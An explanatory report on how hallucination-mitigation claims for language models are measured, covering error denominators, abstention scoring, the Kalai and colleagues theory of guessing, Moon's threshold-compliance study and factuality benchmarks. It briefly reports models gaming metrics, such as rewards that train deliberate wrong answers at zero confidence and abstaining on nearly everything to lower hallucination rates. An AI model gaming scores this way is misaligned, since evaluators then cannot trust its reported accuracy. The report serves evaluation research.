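# Measuring whether hallucination-mitigation methods improve factuality and reasoning robustness

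## What is being measured and how a mitigation claim is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text a word or part of a word at a time. Their output is sometimes fluent, specific and false, which researchers call hallucination. A mitigation method is any change to a model's training, prompting, decoding (the procedure that picks each next word) or tools that is meant to reduce hallucination. Many such methods now exist, and the evidence for each is usually a benchmark score that is better with the method than without it. How much that score supports the claim depends on what the benchmark counts as hallucination, and benchmarks differ widely in this.

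### Four properties that are easy to mix up

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or is not supported by the source the model was given. The simplest case is an invented fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

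Factuality is how well a model's statements agree with facts about the world, and faithfulness is how well they agree with a source the model was given, such as a document or image. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses this distinction to classify hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of unfaithfulness in which a news article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary claims that the regulator rejected it. A summary would also be unfaithful if it added that the vaccine needs very cold storage, which is true but not mentioned in the article.

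An answer can also be faithful to a document but false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town. A user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris", which is true but unfaithful to the document. The faithful answer would have been "Cape Town". So a method that ties a model more closely to its documents can raise faithfulness while passing on every mistake in them.

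Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data. On their view, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest host city. The distinction matters in practice because declining to answer prevents a hallucination without adding knowledge. But outsiders will find the narrower definition hard to apply, because developers seldom let anyone inspect the training data. It is easier to check whether output is false or unsupported, which is the broader definition.

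Reasoning robustness is a model's ability to keep reasoning and answering correctly when a problem changes in ways that should not affect whether the model can solve it. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. The answer is right, but striking out the sevens in 17/74 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A benchmark containing only the first fraction would give this invalid method full marks. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) similarly criticizes standard benchmarks for agents (models that act through tools) because they often reward agents that "luck into" a right answer despite bad reasoning.

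One reason to measure reasoning and factuality separately is that a calculation can fail without any false belief about the world. The term "hallucination" is used loosely here too. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) counts logically contradictory content as hallucination. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word broadly but reports the parts separately. Its 9,448 test items are meant to isolate missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and ignored instructions, and the reasoning items supply the premises to minimize reliance on memory. If a benchmark used a broad definition and reported only a single total, a method that improved only arithmetic could truthfully be said to reduce hallucination.

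Researchers also differ on whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work did so. Both Kim and colleagues and Yona and colleagues want to count only confident errors, which would exclude a wrong answer with an honest "I may be mistaken". This makes some sense because the reader has been warned, but a model that hedged every sentence would then record almost no hallucinations. To address this, Yona and colleagues ask for hedges that track the model's actual uncertainty about each answer.

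### The main families of mitigation

Retrieval and web search give the model relevant documents to use alongside what it learned in training. Decoding changes alter how the model picks the next word without changing its parameters, for instance by contrasting signals from different layers. In self-checking, the model produces several answers or reviews its own draft, then withholds or revises claims that fail the check.

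Training to abstain teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it tends to get wrong. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) also trains a model to verify its own answers and to abstain when they fail the check. Finally, factuality-reward training scores a model's outputs for truth and reinforces the ones that score well.

These methods should affect results differently. Retrieval can correct a wrong answer, whereas abstention can only withhold it, and will withhold some right answers too. Yona and colleagues argue that, on factual questions answered without tools, most gains so far have come from models encoding more facts, and few from improving how well models distinguish facts they have encoded from facts they haven't. A single hallucination score doesn't show which of these changes produced an improvement.

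### The usual test

The standard test compares a baseline model with the same model after a researcher applies the mitigation method. The researcher runs both on the same benchmark, a set of questions with reference answers. A grader marks the replies, and the researcher reports the difference between the two scores.

For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a self-check method on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. In the baseline condition, a model answered each question directly. In the self-check condition, the model wrote two independent answers, then judged whether they were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and abstained if they were not. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted, following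 the scheme in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*.

The baseline matters because it keeps everything except the mitigation method the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, where gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% of the questions wrong and the older o4-mini got 75% wrong. This large difference is useful to someone choosing between the two models, but it doesn't test a mitigation method, because the models differ in many respects and the figures don't show which change caused it.

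Graders, whether people, programs or language models, need rules for awkward cases. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to sort replies to 6,000 questions into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "28.0" is incorrect and "25" is partially correct. On a benchmark without a class for partial answers, someone has to decide how to classify "25", and that decision affects the hallucination rate.

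There are a number of places where this design can mislead:

- Scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing.
- A small difference may be chance variation between runs.
- Reference answers can be wrong, and some questions may have been in the training data.
- A grader can make mistakes, perhaps more of them on one system's style of reply.
- The gain may disappear when someone rewords the questions.
- The baseline may have had less computation to work with. The self-check above calls the model three times per question where a plain answer needs one call.
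- A model tuned to refuse obscure questions may start refusing easy ones, or get worse at coding.
- People's real requests may look nothing like the benchmark.

Reply length can also distort measurements of truthfulness. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts partly hallucinated replies separately from wholly wrong ones. Among models with few wholly wrong answers, the wordier ones tended to have more partial hallucinations. Claude Opus averaged about 25 words per reply, and GPT-5 about 8. A method that only shortens answers can therefore appear to improve truthfulness while making replies less informative, meaning that they contain less of the relevant true content.

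### One result, several verdicts

Even if none of these problems occurs, the choice of measure can determine whether a method appears to improve factuality. On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, the baseline answers all of them and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The modified system gets 45 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 35.

| Measure | Calculation | Baseline | Modified system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
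| Accuracy | right / all questions | 50% | 45% |
| Coverage | attempted / all questions | 100% | 65% |
| Errors per question | wrong / all questions | 50% | 20% |
| Errors per attempt | wrong / attempted | 50% | about 31% |
| Errors per non-correct reply | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 100% | about 36% |
| Complement of accuracy | 100% minus accuracy | 50% | 55% |

The method fails when judged by accuracy. It reduces hallucinations by 60% when they are measured as errors per question, and by 38% when they are measured as errors per attempt. Hallucination increases in the last row because that measure counts every abstention as an error.

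Papers call each of the four error measures in the table a "hallucination rate", or something close to it. *HalluScore* divides by all responses. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which builds its questions from a knowledge graph, leaves abstentions out of the denominator and reports a separate rate for individual wrong facts. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all replies that were not fully correct, including partial answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare agents, does much the same and detects refusals by searching for stock phrases. Wu and colleagues subtract the score from 100.

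These rates are not comparable with one another, and some are easy to misread. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% is a share of only the 61% of questions that the model did not get right, so GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly.

No single denominator is enough on its own. If the baseline in the invented example had declined 35 questions at random, it would have been left with about 32.5 right answers and 32.5 wrong ones. Errors per question would have fallen from 50% to 32.5% without any skill in choosing when to abstain, while errors per attempt would have stayed at 50%. The modified system's fall to 31% in errors per attempt is therefore better evidence that it abstains on the right questions. But a system can game that measure too, by answering only the question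 it is most likely to get right and declining the other 99, so coverage has to be reported alongside it.

Combined scores have the same problem. The index that Jackson and colleagues use subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives the baseline 0 and the modified system 25. They point out that a model that refused every question would also score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

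A subtraction of this kind makes the value judgement visible. The modified system loses 5 right answers and removes 30 wrong ones. It is better overall if, compared with no answer, a wrong answer does more than one sixth as much harm as a right answer does good. That is obviously true for medical dosages but may not be for pub quizzes.

Beating this baseline is still a fairly weak result. Perhaps the unmodified model, if told to answer only when confident, would also have produced 45 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 35 abstentions. In that case, the method has only changed how readily the model abstains, which an instruction could already do. Yona and colleagues think many claims of reduced hallucination reflect only this kind of change, and they ask for a stricter comparison that sets both systems to the same error rate and checks which one gives more useful answers.

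The self-check experiment shows the same split between measures on real models. With the check in place, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 71% to 61%, while the scores published by Kalai and colleagues imply that the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from about 28% to 9%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. Across the four models, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points and the error rate by roughly 10 to 32, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the check for every model. For GPT-5, the check is worthwhile once a wrong answer does about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, the threshold is about half.

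## Theory of scoring and the incentive to guess

A theory by Kalai and colleagues predicts the fall in accuracy under the self-check. They set it out in a 2025 preprint and revised it for a 2026 *Nature* paper, which also reported the self-check experiment. The theory explains why language models learn to produce falsehoods and why the usual way of scoring them gives developers little reason to fix this.

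### Why pretraining produces errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Some of that text is false, which is an obvious source of hallucination. But even if the training text contains no errors, as assumed in the proof, the model still makes some.

Generating valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. Any language model can be used to test whether a text is valid, by accepting the text if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this test performs badly, the model must be giving too much probability to false texts or too little to true ones. Either way, it will generate falsehoods, because its probabilities determine how often it generates each text.

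Kalai and colleagues make this exact with a few definitions:

- V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the probability that the model generates a text in E.
- err_iiv is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the texts it has to judge come from the training distribution, and half are random picks from E.
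- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts that the judge would accept and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

They then prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an erroneous text, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judge's test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the judge rejects valid texts that make up a share s of the training distribution, these texts add only s/2 to err_iiv, since the training distribution supplies half of the test. If δ is also small, about s of the model's output consists of texts that the judge rejects. Valid texts in this rejected group make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are only |V| valid texts and each rejected one has a probability of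 at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the group must be errors.

A birthday the model has never seen illustrates the bound. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. With no reason to prefer any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the judge's cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of its test. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The bound therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

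### What the 20% figure means

Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The singleton rate estimates how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five birthday mentions in the training data concerns a person who appears nowhere else in it, new people are still appearing at about that rate, so roughly one in five future questions will be about someone the model has never seen. The rate doesn't measure how often models fail on facts they have seen only once, which they may well have memorized.

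The full bound subtracts three terms from the singleton rate: 2/|E|, δ, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. With 100 million examples, the sampling term is about 1.5 points, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of about 18% if δ is 0. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term is 90 points, which makes the bound useless.

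A calibrated model can also come close to this floor. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues construct a learner that memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and a 20% singleton rate, their formula gives an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

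The singleton result rests on fairly strong assumptions. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, with one way to write it, and that no pattern connects the answers to different questions. It also assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when facts can be written in several ways or the training data contain mistakes. They also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

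The result doesn't cover every kind of hallucination. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound doesn't imply a minimum error rate. This is consistent with models rarely getting them wrong. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, and models are known for inventing references to them. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the model is a poor fit for this task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They explain miscounted letters in a similar way, since models process text in chunks rather than letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one.

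### Why later training can escape the bound

Calibration is the assumption that matters most for mitigation. In the birthday example, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, because that reply counts as valid. If the training text always states the date, this reply never occurs there, so δ is 1 and the bound drops just below zero. The theorem still holds, but it no longer implies that the model must make errors.

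Pretraining works against this escape because it pushes δ toward zero. If the model generates the texts above the cutoff too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would reduce its training loss. Later stages of training have different objectives and can leave δ large. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

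In this field, a model is usually called calibrated if it is right on, for example, 90% of the answers it is 90% sure about. The theorem instead uses "calibration" to mean matching the training text. A model that always abstains at the right moment would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, but its confidence could still be perfectly accurate.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

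Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't abstain more often, even though doing so could prevent hallucinations, because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is q, it scores q points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better whenever q is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers at random will, on average, score 1 point and make 364 false statements, which still beats the score of a model that declines all 365 questions.

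Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. That credit is small. Under WildBench's grading instructions, unhelpful replies score 3 or 4 out of 10 and fair replies with some factual errors score 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a partly hallucinated answer.

The mathematics here is trivial and I don't think anyone could dispute it.

 

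It is unclear how much hallucination this incentive causes in practice. That depends on how hard developers push for benchmark accuracy when they choose data, architectures and training methods. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers push hard, but their paper doesn't measure the effect. There are also exceptions, including one among OpenAI's own models.

### Scoring with a threshold

In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% versus 22%), but it got 75% of questions wrong, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. o4-mini abstained on only 1% of questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%.

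A scoring rule can correct the incentive to guess by giving partial credit for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. A model with probability q of being correct earns q on average by answering and t by abstaining, so it should answer only if q is above t, the correctness threshold. Kalai and colleagues trace this idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should decline to classify something.

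The same rule can be written as a penalty for errors by subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t. A correct answer still scores 1, an abstention now scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). The penalty is therefore L = t/(1 − t), which gives t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the model should give it when L is 1, for an average gain of 0.2 points, but abstain when L is 3, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average.

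With the published SimpleQA figures, the scores per 100 questions are:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | GPT-5 mini model | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (L = 0) | right | 22 | 24 |
| L = 1 (t = 0.5) | right − wrong | −4 | −51 |
| L = 3 (t = 0.75) | right − 3 × wrong | −56 | −201 |

The GPT-5 mini model scores higher once a wrong answer does more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good (2/49, the two-point difference in accuracy divided by the 49-point difference in error rate). Errors do less harm than that in only a few uses. But both models score below zero at L = 1, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would score higher than either. The GPT-5 mini model was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, and it needed 50% to score zero.

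### Telling the model the stakes

These penalties are a little unfair, since neither model was told about them. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state in the question how errors and abstentions are scored. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

In their rerun of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini without a rubric, GPT-5-mini was again less accurate, at 16.0% against 20.6%, and it abstained on 63.2% of questions. With a rubric that required a best guess on every question, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, and o4-mini's was 20.2%. The original gap in accuracy therefore reflected willingness to guess rather than knowledge.

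GPT-5-mini guessed on about 62 more questions per hundred, which raised its accuracy by about 6 points and its error rate by 56. About 9% of these extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave unprompted. Its abstentions had been fairly well chosen, but accuracy alone scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

The main case study applied open rubrics to the self-check experiment described earlier, using the same four models and questions. Each cell below shows the average score per question, first for the baseline and then for the self-check.

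| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | L = 1, no rubric stated | Accuracy, rubric stated | L = 1, rubric stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

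When the rubric is stated, the self-check does better in every comparison, even on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report that it also does better at L = 3 and L = 9, and they conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt methods like this one.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the self-check already wins at L = 1 when the model isn't told about the penalty. Penalizing errors is therefore enough to reverse the result there. The open rubric is needed only to reverse the result on accuracy, and that condition uses a different method. A model told never to abstain can't use a check that abstains, so the experimenters used another prompt that asked it to choose the better of its two answers. The gains of 1 to 2 points in that column come from choosing between answers and aren't evidence about abstention.

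Stating the rubric in the prompt also makes the baseline harder to beat. At L = 1, the self-check improves Grok 4's score by 0.19 when the baseline prompt omits the rubric, but by only 0.04 when it includes it. The gain falls from 0.23 to 0.12 for GPT-5 and from 0.07 to 0.03 for Claude Opus 4.5, but stays at 0.09 for Gemini 3 Pro. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the rubric did about as well as running the self-check without it, so the instruction alone provided nearly all of the method's benefit, a possibility raised earlier.

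Another limitation is that the self-check used three calls per question, but the experiment didn't give the baseline the same number. The baseline could have used them to take a vote among three answers. The check also can't catch an error that the model makes twice. With no rubric stated, Claude Opus 4.5 still answered about 20% of all questions wrongly after the check, down from about 30%.

At L = 3 and L = 9, all four baselines scored below zero even though the rubric specified the stakes. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. The negative scores could also mean that the models weren't using the threshold, and average scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

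### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these explanations with small open models. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon asked them short factual questions with the rubric from the *Nature* article, and varied both the threshold and the wording around it.

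Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91% of questions. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models had learned that they could abstain, but the threshold that was supposed to determine when they did so had almost no effect.

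With the added line, abstention was already at 93% at the lowest threshold and had little room to rise. Without the line, it started at 24% and had room to rise, but it fell by 5.5 points as the threshold went up. Other wordings also affected abstention more than the threshold did. An instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention.

Moon also checked individual questions for reversals, where a model declines a question at a low threshold but answers it at a higher one. A model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right should never do this. Without the added line, up to 40% of a checkpoint's questions showed reversals. Stating a different threshold might conceivably change the model's estimate, so a reversal doesn't prove that the model ignored the threshold, but it is hard to reconcile with the intended behavior.

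The models largely ignored the threshold even when told how likely they were to be right, so a lack of self-knowledge does not fully explain the problem. Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether they would give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching between answering and abstaining exactly at it, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. They scored 0.18 when the prompt described the choice abstractly and left out the question and answer.

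The models did have some usable information about their own accuracy. Moon asked each model whether its proposed answer was true, converted its response into a probability using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. This procedure answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and the accuracy of those answers rose from 71% to 82% to 89%. But it needs suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA questions and applied it to PopQA questions, it did worse at t = 0.75 than abstaining on everything.

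Training had limited success. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, though it should answer more at a lower threshold. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share answered at a threshold of 0.75 to over 90% for both versions; the two-threshold version had answered 1% without it. Testing either version with a single prompt could therefore have shown a large reduction in hallucination that would disappear when this harmless instruction was added.

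For small open models, a high abstention rate under an open rubric is poor evidence that the model is responding to the stakes. Larger models may be different. Moon's exploratory tests included models of up to 32 billion parameters. In three families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when given its probability of being right, but its abstention rate on real questions still barely changed.

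Unlike Moon's models, the four frontier models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose. That is encouraging, but a model could produce the same pattern by becoming generally more cautious whenever the prompt contains a bigger number. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o also abstained more at higher thresholds, yet declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Testing whether current frontier models do better would require asking them the same questions at several thresholds and checking which questions they decline, as well as how many.

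### Choosing the penalty

Even if a model followed every confidence threshold perfectly, the evaluator would still have to choose one. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym is less harmful than a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. The OpenAI guidelines they cite rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. Under the common penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it has a 51% chance of being right, which is clearly too low for the elevator question.

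Evaluators can avoid committing to one penalty for errors by reporting scores at several penalties, or by reporting the break-even penalty at which the result of the comparison changes. For the two OpenAI models, the break-even penalty is 4%. This figure is useful to readers who disagree about how heavily to penalize errors, because almost all of them will choose a penalty above 4%.

Another approach is to average over thresholds. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards for models that give an answer with a confidence c. The model counts as answering at thresholds below c and abstaining at thresholds above it, and the reward adds up its scores across all thresholds. If all thresholds have equal weight, a correct answer receives c and a wrong one receives c + ln(1 − c). At 90% confidence,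 a correct answer receives 0.9 and a wrong one about −1.4.

The weights still reflect a judgement about how harmful errors are. Weights that decline steadily from low thresholds to high ones produce a reward based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. Under this reward, a wrong answer at 90% confidence loses only 0.81, while a right one earns 0.99. An evaluator who chooses it gives more weight to low-stakes questions, perhaps without noticing.

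Scoring confidence alone would be worse than either version. Under the plain Brier score, with no reward for being correct, a model can get the best possible score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Tan and colleagues found that training with badly designed rewards can produce this kind of selective behavior on practical datasets.

Open rubrics also don't test whether a model can work out the stakes of a question, which matters in use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A test could instead leave the rubric unstated and score each question according to its context, to see whether the model takes more care with the elevator question. Somebody would first have to decide how bad each possible error is.

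## Tests of factual accuracy on fixed question sets

Most evidence for mitigation methods comes from fixed question sets, which have three main designs. In the first, the model answers with one short fact, and a grader compares it with an answer key. In the second, the model writes several paragraphs, and the grader checks each claim. In the third, the model works from documents or web pages, and the grader checks whether those sources support what it wrote. A method that succeeds on one design can fail on another.

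### Short answers

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, was for some years the standard test of truthfulness. Its 817 questions target popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse, probably because they had picked up more of the misconceptions. "I have no comment" counted as a truthful reply, so the test also scored how informative the answers were.

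TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several older tests that are saturated, meaning current models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. A method can still show large gains on a saturated test when applied to a small or old model, but a current model may no longer make the mistakes that the method fixes.

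SimpleQA, the OpenAI question set from the self-check experiment, came out in late 2024 as a harder replacement. A typical question asks for the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim (24 June 1896). The usual summary score, called the F-score, is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of attempted questions. If c is the share of all questions that the model gets right and a is the share it attempts, this simplifies to

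F = 2c / (1 + a)

In the invented example from the first section, the modified system has a higher F-score than the baseline (about 55% versus 50%), even though its accuracy is lower.

The F-score still rewards a fair amount of guessing. One more answer raises it, on average, whenever the chance of being right is above F/2. To maximize its score, a model with an F-score of 56% should therefore answer anything it is at least 28% sure of. That policy is right only if a wrong answer does about 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold rises with the model's own score, so a weak model benefits from less certain guesses than a strong one does. Even for a nearly perfect model, the threshold never exceeds 50%.

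Haas and colleagues at Google reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed questions that shared a source page or closely resembled each other (the original set had 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded), and dropped another 809 because the source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. They then balanced the topics and answer types, and removed or corrected questions whose sources conflicted.

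Resolving the conflicts and accepting a range of values for numerical answers made the test easier, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4%. The team then discarded questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6%. When choosing among similar questions, they had also favored ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Scores on this test are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model errs on ordinary questions, and the test is a little unfair to those three models.

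Scores on SimpleQA Verified have risen quickly. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the original SimpleQA, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking reaches 95.1% with web search and that about 3% of SimpleQA's answers are probably wrong. A better retrieval method could therefore gain only about two points.

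Scores can depend on the prompt as well as the questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* is an independent run of the same 1,000 questions, scored by simple accuracy. Until August 2026, Epoch gave each model only the question. Under that prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Low accuracy for the two Claude models could therefore reflect caution, lack of knowledge or both.

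Epoch now tells models that the task is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The scores are now a better measure of knowledge, but they no longer measure how a model behaves when it is unsure. A model that almost never declines will give a false answer nearly every time it doesn't know the true one. A method that gets models to decline when unsure would therefore show no benefit under this prompt, even if it worked well in other settings.

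### A penalty for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience uses the opposite instruction. Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tell each model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The model has no search tool. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One is about the type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on super.prop.

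An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications. It revised ambiguous drafts and discarded those that tested knowledge of the source rather than the subject, such as a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last edited. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to keep the final set hard.

The main score is right answers minus wrong ones, with the penalty of 1 from the previous section, and runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers count as zero, like abstentions. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

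Artificial Analysis also publishes the hallucination rate described in the first section, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of the replies that were not fully correct. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Jackson and colleagues gave a main score of 20 for the same run, so GPT-5.5 must have answered 57 − 20 = 37% of all questions wrongly, which is 86% of the 43% it did not get fully correct. The remaining 6% were partial answers or abstentions. Depending on how many were abstentions, the model got between 37% and 39% of its attempted questions wrong, less than half the hallucination rate.

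The 86% hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, when it doesn't give the right one. This measure can make a method that adds knowledge look harmful. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. If a mitigation method then supplies the right answer to 10 of the declined questions, the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, although the model makes no new false statement.

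A very low hallucination rate can also be uninteresting. In August 2026, the lowest rate that Jackson and colleagues listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The most accurate model they listed was Claude Fable 5, with 65% accuracy. A model as small as MiniCPM5-1B can't store many obscure facts, so it presumably reached 1% by declining to answer almost every question. Declining is good behavior for a small model, but few people would choose such a model as a source of information.

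Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026 but kept its definition of the hallucination rate. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, repaired others, and changed the grading model. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, so a baseline's score on the old version is not comparable with a modified system's score on the new one.

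At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

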